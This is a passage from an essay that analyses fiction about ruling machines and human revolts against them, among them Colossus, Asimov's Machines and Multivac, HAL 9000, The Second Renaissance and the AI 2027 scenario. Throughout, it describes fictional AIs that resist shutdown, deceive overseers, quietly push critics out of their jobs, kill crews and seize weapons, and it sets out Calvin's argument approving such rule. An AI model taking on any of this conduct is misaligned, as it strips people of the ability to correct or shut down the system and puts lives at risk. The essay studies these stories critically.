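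The inventor, an old man named Sledge, turns out to be the lodger over Underhill's garage. After a physical force he had discovered led to a war that ruined Wing IV, he lost his faith in people and built machines that could save them from themselves. He took great care that no human could ever tamper with the Central. He realised his mistake only when a stranger broke in and tried to kill him. He learned that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they were happy with the humanoids. He tried to rewrite the Prime Directive, and the machines stopped him too. He had exempted himself from their care, but the exemption ranked below the Directive.

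Sledge has been on the run for nearly fifty years. He has gone back with weapons three times and failed each time. He has also published his science on several planets so that people there could defend themselves, but the humanoids believed that people with such dangerous knowledge needed more protection, and they always arrived too soon. Now he and Underhill are building a device on a kitchen table 109 light-years from Wing IV that should set off the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas.

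They aim the device and switch it on, and nothing happens. A humanoid breaks the lock and explains that the machines learned how to shield the Central from the equipment of the man who had come to kill Sledge. The machines also knew about the device all along, and let Sledge finish it because it will give them a new source of energy. Their reactors had been using up a limited supply of heavy metals, and the device solves a shortage that might eventually have stopped them.

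Sledge collapses and gives up his exemption so that the machines can treat him. The next day he is sitting up in hospital with a bandaged head, cheerful and a little vague. A humanoid says it has removed a tumour that made him imagine he was an engineer. Sledge remarks that the humanoids are pretty wonderful, whoever designed them. On the drive home, a terrified Underhill insists that he is perfectly happy too and won't need an operation.

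Forster's people come to love their machine over generations, while Sledge acquires the same attachment suddenly, through brain surgery. After that, asking people whether they are content reveals little. Sledge says he is content because the machines have altered his brain, and Underhill says so for fear of the same operation.

The people of Two Rivers have hardly had time to forget how to cook or drive when Sledge attacks, so losing the machines would still do them fairly little harm. He fails because the machines are stronger. The story also raises a problem for the advice to revolt early. It was already too late for Underhill on the day the shop opened, because Sledge had finished the Central decades before the first humanoid reached Two Rivers. Only Sledge could easily have stopped it, at a time when he was still proud of it.

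### *Colossus*

In Jones's *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, people give their power away all at once. Charles Forbin has designed a computer to control America's nuclear weapons. Keith Roysdon explains in CrimeReads' *The forgotten 1970 thriller that warned us about AI* (2026) that the president wants to remove emotion and flawed thinking from decisions that could end the world. In the novel, the president is eager to give up the burden, though Forbin has doubts. The computer is in a bomb-proof bunker deep in the Rocky Mountains, and nobody can get in once it is running, because an enemy who reached it could switch it off and defeat the deterrent.

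Colossus soon reports that there is another system, a similar computer called Guardian that the Soviet Union has built. The two governments warily let the machines talk to each other. In the film, they are alarmed by how fast the machines are learning and cut the link. Colossus demands that they restore it, and when they refuse, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. The governments restore the link in time to stop one missile, but the other destroys a Soviet town.

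After that the rebels work in secret. Colossus watches Forbin day and night, so he persuades it that he needs private evenings with a mistress, and his colleague Cleo Markham plays the part to carry messages. Programmers try to overload the computer, but it notices and orders their execution. Technicians begin disabling the missiles' warheads, a few at a time, under cover of routine maintenance. Colossus has known about that too, and during a worldwide broadcast it detonates two missiles in their silos, killing thousands, to teach people not to interfere.

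The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film calls Colossus an AI "of the old school", emotionless and arrogant, in contrast to the neurotic HAL of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Colossus is harder to defeat because it never panics or makes mistakes out of anger. But the rebels' main problem is that they can't act in the open. They have to pass messages in a bedroom, so they won't recruit many people.

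People in the film grow their own food and run their own power stations, and if Colossus vanished, the two countries would go back to guarding their own missiles, as they had done shortly before. They depend on Colossus only institutionally, in that orders to fire no longer pass through any human being, so "dependence" is almost the wrong word. The withdrawal-cost model doesn't help here, because being without Colossus would do little harm, but trying to give it up leads to the destruction of a town.

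Jones's sequels have an outlandish plot in which the rebels learn, only after they have won, that people had come to need Colossus for defence. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, people finally disable the computer with help from Mars. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians explain that they wanted it out of the way so they could take half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

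The film did badly at the box office but has found new admirers this year. In *We are all living inside of an obscure sci-fi film from 1970*, the blogger Jim (2026) thinks it might turn out to be the most prophetic film ever made. In an essay published in December, Roysdon dwells on a shot that lasts a few seconds. It shows a boy in the crowd gathered to hear Colossus announce its plans for mankind, wearing a T-shirt with the computer's logo, a stylised eye. Roysdon concludes that the boy is a fan and that somebody is making money from the shirts. He sees the same eagerness in the way some people embrace AI today. He contrasts this eagerness with a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives."

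The shirt may be weaker evidence than Roysdon thinks, because the boy could have bought it while Colossus was still a national triumph. Attachment also makes little difference in this film. Colossus tells Forbin at the end that people will come to love it in time, but it already rules by threat and would do so even if everybody hated it.

The free trials in Two Rivers seem closer to how people are adopting AI now than the president's ceremony does. The film is a better guide to the narrower danger of giving a machine irrevocable control of weapons.

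### Two versions from 2025

The film *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has a similar threat, but removing the AI would have very different consequences. An AI called the Entity has spread through the world's computer networks and is seizing nuclear arsenals one country at a time. It also has human followers, some of them inside governments. Nobody granted it authority over society, so it isn't a ruling machine in the usual sense, but everybody depends on the networks it occupies. Officials warn the hero, Ethan Hunt, that destroying the Entity could also bring down cyberspace and the economies that run on it.

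This is a good way to update Forster. Modern countries depend on their networks materially and institutionally, whether or not there is an AI inside them, so an AI that gets in can use that dependence as protection without having helped anyone.

The film then lets its heroes avoid the choice. The Entity needs a secure vault to survive the nuclear war it is planning. Hunt's team use the vault as bait, trap the Entity on a small storage device and pull the device out at the right moment, so the networks survive. The American president's advisers want her to attack the other nuclear powers before the Entity can use their missiles, but she takes her own arsenal offline instead. She is in effect refusing the deal that the president in *Colossus* gladly made, and she can refuse because people still control the weapons.

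*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario that reads like a story. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as a month-by-month account of how AI might develop. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to build better ones. In October 2027 the press learns that researchers suspect the newest system, Agent-4, of working against them. A small committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival only about two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings.

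In one ending, the committee carries on with some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people. Agent-5 is charming and extremely useful, and officials who work with it feel that losing it would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. These officials show both skill dependence and attachment. Agent-5 gains more and more authority, the economy booms, and nobody seriously tries to take power back. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

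In the other ending, the committee slows down. Researchers cut off the channel that copies of Agent-4 use to share their thoughts, catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and go back to an older, weaker system. They then build new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a handful of people end up with enormous power.

The two endings differ because OpenBrain can still reverse course in October 2027 without giving up much. Its staff still have the older system, and stopping would mean a smaller lead over China. A few months later, stopping would mean a much greater loss, and the people who would have to accept that loss no longer want to. Butler's professor thought in generations, and a deadline of forty years would leave time for several elections and an official inquiry. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give their committee weeks. The decision also depends on rivalry, as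 it did for the mill owner, because the committee's best reason to keep a machine it distrusts is that somebody else will have one soon.

### Whether the authors rig the endings

A sceptic can reply that revolts fail in these stories because the writers wanted them to. Forster made the air deadly, Williamson revealed the shield around the Central a few pages from the end, and Jones left out the off switch. Any of them could easily have let the revolt succeed, as Philip K. Dick did when he had his rebels smash Vulcan 3. Doom also makes an ending memorable, and fiction in general is biased toward good plots.

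This is a correct objection to counting defeats. The number of novels in which late revolts fail is no evidence of how often they would fail in life. *AI 2027* is a partial exception, because it explains that its writers worked forward one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, and added the hopeful one afterwards. But they still chose what the researchers would notice and when the newspapers would hear of it.

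The best answer is to ask who closed the way out and why, rather than who wins. The characters nearly always did it themselves, for ordinary reasons. Forbin's computer has no off switch because an enemy might have used it. Sledge sealed the Central against selfish and fanatical people, and the seal kept him out too. Forster's committee got rid of masks that hardly anyone wore. These choices are plausible without a villain or much contrivance by the author. In the country below sea level, parliament would surely guard the pump computer against saboteurs, with locks that would also keep out a later parliament. After thirty years without a flood, parliament would probably stop paying for practice on the hand pumps.

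In these stories, a failed revolt also seems to make the next one harder. The bones around Forster's exits discourage anyone from following the rebels, the humanoids learn about shields from an assassin, and Colossus explodes its missiles as a lesson. This seems plausible outside fiction too, and it complicates the advice to revolt early, because a weak early revolt may be worse than none.

Removing a convenient detail from a story shows how much the plot depends on it. Forster's story holds up best without its convenient detail, the unbreathable air on the surface. Forster partly removes it himself, because Kuno meets a woman who lives on the surface, and he dies believing that other people are alive there, so some people can evidently breathe the air. Vashti's neighbours are trapped mainly by weak bodies, a ban on masks and the belief that nothing lives outside. Even in good air, most of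 them could not have climbed the shaft or found food.

Without the shield in "With Folded Hands", Sledge would stop every humanoid on every planet at once. Underhill's family would be left in a house with doors and taps they can't work. Planets where the humanoids had been in charge for decades would be far worse off, because nobody alive there would ever have run a farm or a hospital. Sledge spends fifty years trying to stop the humanoids and never mentions what people would do afterward. The story would still be about dependence, but the revolt would no longer come too late for Two Rivers.

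*Colossus* depends most on its author's choices. If Forbin had a switch to turn the machine off, the story would end in an afternoon with little harm to anyone. Jones had a good reason to leave the switch out, since an enemy could use it, but the government had other options. It could have built connections to the missiles that stopped working unless officials renewed them by hand every month. This would hardly have weakened the deterrent, since a nuclear war takes less than a day. Colossus would still have had up to a month to make threats, so the plan might have failed anyway, but the rebels would have had a better chance than they did in the story, where they relied on a few technicians and a pretend love affair.

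## The view that the machine governs well and revolt is a mistake

In several of Isaac Asimov's stories, it is far from clear that the people who rebel against ruling computers should win. The computers end war and hunger and seldom hurt anybody, and their opponents tend to look foolish or selfish.

According to the argument from good government, what matters about a ruler is how well people live under it, and people live better under the machine than they would under any government likely to replace it. Whoever overthrows it therefore makes almost everyone worse off. This holds even if people could leave the machine without harm. Forster's people couldn't, because they would have suffocated. Asimov's people might be able to, but they would still be giving up a better government for a worse one.

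### How the Machines remove their opponents

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), takes place in 2052. Four computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, run the world economy. They count as robots, so they obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people unless that breaks the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the other two.

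Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks the Machines have ended a very old pattern of conflict. People fought over dynasties, then over religion, colonies and ideology. Each conflict seemed inevitable. For example, people believed that Europe could not be half Catholic and half Protestant. Force never settled any of these conflicts, and people eventually stopped caring about them. Now it hardly matters who owns a factory, because any owner would run it as the Machines advise. Owners follow the advice voluntarily because it is good.

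But small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal is two months late, and output has fallen at a Spanish mercury mine. The Machines should not make such errors, and no human can check the Machines, because engineers used each generation to design the next, through ten generations. When Byerley had someone ask a Machine about the steel, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

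Byerley tours the regions and finds members of the Society for Humanity behind one problem after another. The Society is a small group of powerful men who hate taking orders from a computer. He concludes that they are trying to discredit the Machines by ignoring their advice. He wants to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and make every applicant for an executive or technical job swear not to belong to it.

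The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him he is wrong. When an executive ignores advice, the Machine learns how far and in which direction he tends to stray, and adjusts its next advice to compensate. As an invented example, suppose a manager always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine recommends. To get 1,000 tons, the Machine recommends about 909. Disobedience therefore can't explain the errors, and Calvin infers that the Machines made them deliberately.

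She starts from the First Law. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the law becomes a duty not to let humanity come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely cause is the destruction of the Machines. So they have to protect themselves, which they do by easing their enemies out of important jobs.

Rama Vrasayana, for example, ran an iodine plant. The Machine let a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning him to modernise, and he ended up working for the rival as an engineer. Francisco Villafranca was in charge of the canal, and part of it caved in because his figures had ignored heavy rain. He swore that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time, but nobody believed him, and he quit.

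If Calvin is right, people's dependence on the Machines has changed how the Three Laws apply to them. A robot's own survival is supposed to rank below any human order, so the Machines would have obeyed an order to shut down when nobody needed them. Once people would suffer from losing them, self-protection becomes part of the First Law and outranks that order. The Machines would then refuse to shut down even if they had no ambition or fear of death.

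### Why Calvin approves

Byerley protests that the Society must then be right, and that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." She says people have always been at the mercy of the climate, the fortunes of war and economic forces they did not understand, and now the Machines understand those forces. She also doubts that people know what is good for them. They might be happier in farming villages or in a caste society. If so, the Machines will take them there, and it would be better not to tell them, because they would resist. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin suggests it may be wonderful.

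The best evidence for Calvin's view is how mildly the Machines treat their opponents. Vrasayana loses some pay and responsibility. Byerley is a decent man, but his own plan would have banned an organisation and denied people what he admits are basic civil liberties. Asimov adds a joke, since Calvin believes Byerley is secretly a robot, which would make her, the one who approves of the Machines, the only human in the room.

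But her claim that people never had a say is too hasty. Nobody controls a drought, but people facing one can argue about what to do and change course if they get it wrong. Under the Machines, they would not know there was anything to argue about. She also plays down the cave-in. Nobody died, but if the Machine gave Villafranca bad figures for a huge excavation, it put his workers at risk, and he lost his reputation over a mistake he did not make.

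A worse problem is that Byerley can't tell whether Calvin is right. He sees odd errors, a refusal to explain them, and critics losing their jobs, but he might see the same things if the Machines were breaking down or had begun to pursue some purpose of their own. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change his mind, so if he began by thinking the odds were nine to one that the Machines were benevolent, he should still think so. Calvin's confidence has to come from the First Law, and after ten rounds of machine-aided design nobody can check that the law still works as intended. She concedes that she is guessing, based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

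Anyone making this argument also needs to say who would be worse off. In the Tropic Region, which has plenty of new land and untapped oil, the official in charge says his people could manage without the Machine if they had to, though perhaps more slowly. The Eastern Region feeds 1.7 billion people with the help of some two thousand strains of yeast, and the Machine plans for the different needs of each. Losing the Machine might delay canals in Nigeria but cause famine in Shanghai, so a revolt could be a mistake in the Eastern Region and quite reasonable in the Tropic Region.

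Readers disagree about whose side Asimov was on. A critic at Asimov Reviews finds the story weak and sees in it a "golden picture" of a world under the Three Laws, while a March 2026 Deseret News article argues that Asimov left the verdict to the reader. The text seems to lean towards Calvin. She wins every exchange, and in her last words in the book she describes robots as standing between mankind and destruction.

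### A ruler that wants to die

In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), the ruler is Multivac, the computer that picks the voter in "Franchise". It directs the economy and predicts each day's crimes from the files it keeps on each of four billion people, and murder has almost disappeared.

In exchange, people tell Multivac everything, including their most secret thoughts. Quimby, who runs a complaints department, thinks peace and prosperity are too abstract to make up for this. So everyone also gets a personal reward, the right to walk into a booth and ask Multivac any question.

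Multivac takes on more work as it succeeds. About five years ago it added wife-beating to the list of crimes it predicts, and the chairman of the corrections board, who hopes to finish his term without a single murder, now wants it to predict disease as well.

Then Multivac predicts a crime so serious that two civil servants hide it from the chairman. They have the suspect, Joseph Manners, arrested before he has done anything, which is illegal. Every step they take raises the probability of the crime, from 12.3 per cent at first to 17.3 per cent after they confine him to his house and 22.4 per cent after they take him away.

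Manners is innocent. His sixteen-year-old son Ben goes to a booth to ask how to free him, and Multivac gives Ben instructions that would have him pull a lever inside the computer and burn out enough circuits to disable it for months. The warning named the father because Multivac keeps a minor's data in his parent's file. Officials catch Ben just in time. One of them, Ali Othman, then asks Multivac what it wants more than anything, and it answers, "I want to die." According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, Othman explains that Multivac carries all the world's troubles and is tired.

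In this story the people stay loyal while the machine plots to end its own rule. Their loyalty makes sense, since one official expects the loss of Multivac to be more or less the end of the world. But the argument from good government assumes that the government will stay good. People respond to Multivac's competence by asking it to do more, until it can't bear the load. Othman suspects that it will try again and may learn to lie. Even people who think the machine governs perfectly therefore have a reason to remain able to manage without it.

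### "The Life and Times of Multivac"

Seventeen years later, Asimov wrote another Multivac story for *The New York Times Magazine* and let the rebel win. *The Best of Creative Computing* (1976), an anthology from a magazine for computer hobbyists, reprinted it. In a preface, Asimov explained that arguments about man and machine get lost in emotion and side issues when people set them in the present, so he moved the question several centuries ahead, to a world with few people and an immensely powerful machine.

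Catastrophes have killed most of humanity. Computers saved the survivors, directed the recovery and eventually merged into Multivac. Five million people now live "in perfect comfort", scattered over a planet of parkland that fifty million robots tend. People may live as they like unless Multivac judges that their choices would reduce human happiness. They need permission to have children or take up a life's work.

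The story opens with the trial of Simon Hines, who tried to smash one of the nearly one million outlets through which people talk to Multivac. He failed to destroy even that one. Multivac is the judge and needs no prosecution or defence. Ronald Bakst, a man in his nineties who saw the attack, has to testify, and Hines loses all his work permits for two years. Bakst says afterwards that Multivac knew the facts anyway, so keeping quiet would have made him an accessory without helping Hines.

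He loses his friends over his testimony. Noreen, who has lived with him for five years, walks out, and nobody speaks to him for fifteen days. But testifying helps him win Multivac's good will, which he has been cultivating for years. He used to belong to the Congress, a self-appointed group of fourteen who want to be free of Multivac. He left because they only talked. Asimov explains that Multivac lets people say anything they like, because talk is unimportant, but prevents or punishes acts.

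Bakst's chosen work is designing mathematical games. Through one about networks like Multivac's, he has become convinced that every network has at least one point where all the currents can converge under the right conditions, and that breaking the connection there would cause overloads to spread from part to part until everything failed. This is doubtful as mathematics, because engineers can give a network alternative routes and enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one connection. Asimov needs the theorem so that one old man can disable Multivac by hand.

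Multivac also knows about the weak point and guards it too well for anyone to get near. So Bakst asks for a private interview and brings Multivac a problem about combinations of genes. Multivac objects that listing them all would take longer than the universe will last. Bakst says he needs only the more probable ones, and argues that the work is worthwhile because the right combination might produce people who are happier to leave decisions to Multivac. Multivac calls this good and agrees to spend some time on it.

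Over the next two months small things begin to fail. Bakst needs four attempts to return a call from Noreen. When he gets through, he is standing at the site of the long-gone city of Denver, and images of all fourteen members of the Congress appear around him to put him on trial. They have found out about the genes and accuse him of trying to breed a race of slaves. If they convict him, no human being will ever speak to him again.

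Bakst says in his defence that he used the problem to distract Multivac. The problem has no end, and Multivac's own ethics oblige it to keep trying, because by its standards nothing could make people happier than accepting its rule. It has put all its spare circuits on the task and is too busy to notice this conversation. It also trusts Bakst, who tells the others he worked hard for that trust, "since only with trust is there the possibility of betrayal." While he talks, he strolls up to the guarded grid and uncouples a joint with one sharp yank.

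The soft noise of the computer stops. Bakst tells the fourteen images that nobody can rebuild Multivac and that he has given them their freedom. They stare at him and say nothing. He reminds them that they have always talked of freedom, and the story ends with him asking, less certainly, "Isn't that what you want?"

### Worth and safety

Bakst and Noreen argue before any of this, over a lunch he orders by pressing buttons. He points out that people now live long, secure and happy lives. "We live worthlessly now," she replies. She doesn't want to go back to the twentieth century. She accepts that people once needed Multivac's help, but thinks they have learned their lesson and that more help will "soften us to death." When he asks how well people would run the farms and mines, she says, "Well enough. Better, with practice." He says they can choose their own work. She answers that they can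 do so only if the work is unimportant, and that Multivac can take even that away, as it did from Hines.

Noreen can accept everything Bakst says about comfort and longer life, because her complaint is that nothing people do makes any difference. Asimov had given that complaint some support in "The Evitable Conflict", where the official in charge of Europe compares her sleepy region to Greece under the Romans and calls that "a sort of death, but it was restful". But the Tropics are full of energy under the same kind of Machine, so a ruling computer may not be what makes people listless.

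The weak point in her argument is "well enough", for which she offers no evidence. Nobody in the story has run a mine without Multivac. If she is wrong, her two grandchildren will be among those who suffer.

Bakst is partly acting in the conversation, since he can't safely tell Noreen what he is planning, but safety and long life are good whether or not he means what he says. His plot also counts against Noreen in one respect, because she dismisses his mathematical games as a way to amuse himself, and one of them turns out to be the most important work anyone in the story does.

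The Congress gives little reason to trust people to govern themselves. It tries to skip Bakst's defence because its members think they have heard it before, and it nearly cuts off the one person who can give it what it wants. Multivac convicted a guilty man and, by Bakst's reckoning, punished him less crudely than people once would have.

Multivac's eager response to the gene problem counts against the view that it governs well. It measures its success by human happiness, and by that measure creating people who enjoy being ruled is as good as ruling them better. As Noreen points out, its rule would have become permanent if it had found the right combination of genes. This is the best reason in the story for wanting Multivac gone, but it is awkward for Bakst because he gave Multivac the idea.

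The ending shows that the revolt succeeds and, if Bakst is right, that nobody can reverse it, but it leaves open whether the revolt was a mistake. The silence may be shock, or it may mean that the fourteen enjoyed opposing Multivac and never expected to have to replace it. The robots in the distance are still working, so nobody will go hungry that evening, but Asimov doesn't indicate how long they can continue without the computer that kept them in order.

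Bakst also made an irreversible decision for all of humanity by himself, without consulting the other five million people, which is the kind of thing the Congress held against Multivac. He could hardly have held a vote without alerting the machine, but this meant he could ask people what they wanted only after it was too late for their answer to matter.

### Machines that give up their rule

Forty years before Noreen worried about going soft, John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935) gave a ruler the same worry. At the end, the ruler abandons people for their own good. The blogger mporcius (2021), who reviews old science fiction, describes the story in detail and finds its moral familiar, but cites the editor Lester del Rey's view that it went against what readers believed in 1935, when every science fiction fan longed for machines to make everything easy.

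After leaving the planet that built it, the Machine comes to Earth in the 1950s, wipes out disease and takes over the government and the economy. By the early twenty-second century most people lounge about or play games. A few have old-fashioned hobbies, such as growing vegetables. Tal Mason has built a propeller plane, which the Machine forbids him to fly because it is dangerous.

Then every device in the world stops. The Machine announces that its builders ordered it to improve life, but it has realised that solving everyone's problems makes life worse, at least for humanity as a whole. It points out that many of the hobbyists know how to grow food, and it leaves. Most people turn into savages and cannibals. Mason and a small group of self-taught people escape to an abandoned city in the north and get some of its old technology working.

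Campbell's Machine accepts that a ruler should govern well, but adds that the ruler's subjects must still be able to manage without it. By that standard, the way it leaves is strange. It could have spent thirty years teaching people to farm, or turned off the food dispensers one day a week. It can wipe out disease, so it should have been able to think of such measures. A blurb on the book site Worlds Without End calls its parting gift to mankind "the ultimate but most unwanted", which seems fair.

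The ending casts doubt on the Machine's theory as well. After a few generations, the descendants of Mason's settlers drift south to where food grows on trees. They lose the will to work and begin to worship the Machine, whose name has become "Gaht". Fruit trees have had the same effect on them as the Machine had on their ancestors. If any easy life has this effect, getting rid of the ruling machine won't prevent it.

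As mporcius reads the story, Campbell thought that comfort damages people's heredity as well as their culture. In a sequel, alien conquerors improve humanity by selective breeding. A few generations of comfort would not damage heredity, but they could easily wipe out practical skills. That loss would be serious, though people can relearn skills if someone teaches them.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in the mid-1990s, a programmer named Lawrence builds an AI, Prime Intellect, that follows the Three Laws literally and gains the power to rearrange matter at will. Since it may not let a human come to harm, it makes everyone immortal and grants their wishes in a virtual world. Caroline, who was dying of cancer before it saved her, can ask for any amount of pain but not for death. According to the publisher's summary on Goodreads, she finds no meaning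 in a life of "purposeless ease".

Prime Intellect eventually gives up its rule, and Caroline and Lawrence start again without technology. According to the summary on the website Unearned Wisdom, Caroline later wonders whether she did the right thing, because their descendants struggle and could use the knowledge Lawrence still had. She keeps it from them anyway, and dies at 770. Much like Calvin's Machines, she decides what other people are better off not knowing. Williams outlined a sequel in which everyone wakes up back in Cyberspace and a new pair of characters succeeds where Caroline and Lawrence failed.

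### Whether contentment counts

Defenders of a ruling machine will want to point out how happy its subjects are. The usual objection is that a ruler can shape what its subjects want. People who can't have something often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A machine could shape preferences slowly through upbringing, quickly through surgery, as Williamson's humanoids do, or through breeding, as Multivac hoped to do.

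The objection is a strong one, because contentment is evidence of good government only if people would be less content under bad government.

But the argument that the machine governs well doesn't depend on people being content. Byerley's case for the Machines rests mainly on the absence of war and famine, and famine kills people regardless of what they have learned to want. When Bakst tells Noreen that people live long, secure and happy lives, the objection weakens only the claim that they are happy. The argument does need someone other than the machine to check such claims, though. At Hines's trial, for example, anyone who wanted to know how many people were watching would have had to ask Multivac.

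The objection also goes too far if it means that shaped wishes never count, because parents and schools shape everybody's wishes, including the rebels'. It seems better to ask how the shaping happened, and whether people could hear the other side, change their minds and act on it. Asimov's machines pass about half of this test. The Society for Humanity holds a conference in New York every year, and Multivac lets the Congress talk as much as it likes, but people who act on what they hear may lose their work.

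The opinion of people who have lived both with and without the machine should count for more, as long as the machine has not tampered with them. In "The Evitable Conflict" the Machines have been running in earnest for only about a decade, so every adult remembers what came before, and the satisfaction of most of them is some evidence that the Machines govern well. In Bakst's time nobody can compare the two, and Noreen dismisses accounts of the old world as tales to frighten people. People can therefore best judge a ruling machine in its first few decades, when giving it up would also do them the least harm.

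## The view that the humans are the betrayers

In Asimov's story, Bakst openly tells the Congress that he betrayed Multivac's trust, and nobody objects on Multivac's behalf. Other writers have taken the machine's side, in stories where people turn on a machine that has served them well and are largely to blame for the disaster that follows. Most of these machines are servants rather than rulers, but people have given them work or weapons that are hard to take back.

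Humans who attack an AI they empowered may wrong it, if a machine can be wronged. The attack may also be reckless, because a machine that would have gone on serving them may fight for its survival, even if it has no feelings.

Striking first does not by itself make the humans the betrayers. In the film *Terminator 2* (1991), as Rojas (2026) recounts in *Forget Skynet*, the American defence network Skynet becomes self-aware, frightened people try to shut it down, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. Few viewers can have thought of Skynet as the injured party, since most of the people it killed had done nothing to it.

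### HAL's orders

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for the outer planets. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are hibernating. HAL controls the air and the doors, and beats Poole at chess.

HAL also knows the real purpose of the voyage, which is to follow up a discovery of alien origin. The mission's planners built HAL to report information accurately, but they have ordered it to keep this purpose from Bowman and Poole. The film leaves HAL's motives unclear, while the novel attributes them to this conflict. Rojas quotes an early screenplay in which Mission Control finds that HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie" were incompatible.

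In the film, HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts can find nothing wrong with it, and a twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in one of the ship's pods, where they think HAL can't hear them, and agree to disconnect it if the part keeps working, but HAL reads their lips.

HAL uses a pod to kill Poole while he is outside putting the part back. When Bowman goes after him, HAL turns off the life support of the three crew members in hibernation and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's modules one by one. HAL pleads with him and sings "Daisy Bell" as its mind fails. Bowman then learns the purpose of the mission from a recorded message.

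The mission planners broke trust first, by making HAL deceive astronauts who relied on both HAL and their superiors for their lives. Bowman and Poole deceive HAL too, but only after it has made an error, on a ship where a computer's error could kill everyone. They also mean to wait for evidence before they act. HAL has been badly treated, but not by the people it kills.

The crew need HAL less than they seem to. In the pod, they discuss cutting off its higher functions while leaving the automatic systems running. Bowman later does roughly this, and the ship carries him on to Jupiter. They needed machinery to keep the air fresh, but it didn't have to be capable of forming opinions. They underestimate the danger of planning the change, though Bowman does wonder how HAL would feel about being disconnected. Researchers now examine that question in real AI models by letting them learn that they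 are about to be replaced.

In *2010*, the 1984 film of Clarke's sequel, Dr Chandra reactivates HAL, the computer he designed. The crew of a second ship need HAL's help to escape, but escaping means leaving it behind to be destroyed, and at first they lie to it about the danger. Chandra finally tells HAL the truth, and it agrees to help. The film suggests that HAL would have been a loyal colleague all along if people had been honest with it. But nobody aboard could have known HAL would agree, and they would all have died if it had refused.

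### "The Second Renaissance"

"The Second Renaissance" (2003), a two-part animated film directed by Mahiro Maeda, tells how the war in *The Matrix* began. Robots work loyally for a rich and idle humanity until one of them, B1-66ER, learns that its owner plans to scrap it. It kills the owner and the mechanic who was to deactivate it. At its trial, it explains that it did not want to die. The court has it destroyed, and governments then set out to destroy robots everywhere, despite protests from robots and some humans.

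The surviving robots go into exile in the Middle East and found a country called Zero One. Its products are so good and so cheap that its economy booms while the human economies decline. The United Nations imposes a blockade. Zero One sends two ambassadors to propose peaceful relations, and the delegates have them thrown out. Human forces then attack Zero One with nuclear weapons, which do less damage to machines than to people, and the machines advance across the world. In desperation, humans black out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines win anyway and start using human bodies for energy.

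B1-66ER relies on its owner to keep it, and he breaks that trust first, though it is unclear whether a person can betray a household appliance. The robot responds by killing two people, so the court's decision to punish it is unsurprising. Destroying the other robots for what one of them did is much harder to defend. By the time of the blockade, people's best complaint against Zero One is that it sells things they want to buy.

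People have come to need the goods they buy from the robots. They drive the robots out of their homes and then buy what the robots make abroad. The exile has therefore spared them most of the hardship of giving up robots, and they have not used the time to learn to do without them. The blockade would have forced them to learn, but they go to war instead.

There is reason to distrust this history, which the film presents as a file from the archives of Zion, the last human city. *The Matrix Reloaded*, released the same year, reveals that the machines let people found Zion and that the machines destroy it from time to time. They have therefore had several chances to edit its archives. Neither film indicates that they did, but a history that blames humans at nearly every step would serve their interests.

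### The quarians and the geth

In the *Mass Effect* video games, which the Canadian studio BioWare began releasing in 2007, aliens called quarians turn on the geth, machines they built as labourers and soldiers. A single geth program is not very clever, but nearby geth become more intelligent when they network, so the quarians created thinking machines without quite intending to. About three centuries before the games begin, geth started asking their owners whether they had souls. The quarians panicked and tried to shut them all down. The geth fought back and won, and the surviving quarians have lived on a fleet of ageing ships ever since.

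Players first hear about the quarians' war with the geth from Tali, a young quarian, who argues that the geth were bound to rebel once they understood their position, so her ancestors had to act first. Legion, a geth whom players meet in *Mass Effect 2* (2010), gives a different account. *Mass Effect 3* (2012) adds recordings of quarians who died trying to protect the geth. The geth let the last quarians escape and have looked after the empty home world, Rannoch, since then.

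The geth had done nothing to alarm their owners except ask a question, so the quarians broke the trust. Tali's defence still deserves serious consideration, because her ancestors could not read the geth's minds and knew how they had treated them. Suppose they thought the geth had an even chance of revolting if left alone, and that a revolt would certainly succeed. Waiting then leads to defeat half the time. Striking first makes war certain, so it is safer only if it works more than half the time. If the chance of a revolt was one in ten, a first strike would have to work more than nine times in ten, and the threshold would be higher still after counting the casualties of a war the quarians win.

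The geth did wrong too. They killed most of the quarian species, including a great many people who could have had no part in the decision.

The quarians had come to need the geth's labour, but nearly all the harm they suffered came from the fighting rather than from losing that labour. Exile then created a worse dependence. After generations in sterile ships, their immune systems are so weak that they can't safely leave their sealed suits. If the player manages to make peace in the third game, the quarians depend on the geth again, but this time the geth help by choice. They work with the quarians to resettle Rannoch and even run inside their suits to help their bodies adapt.

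### Masters who need their servants

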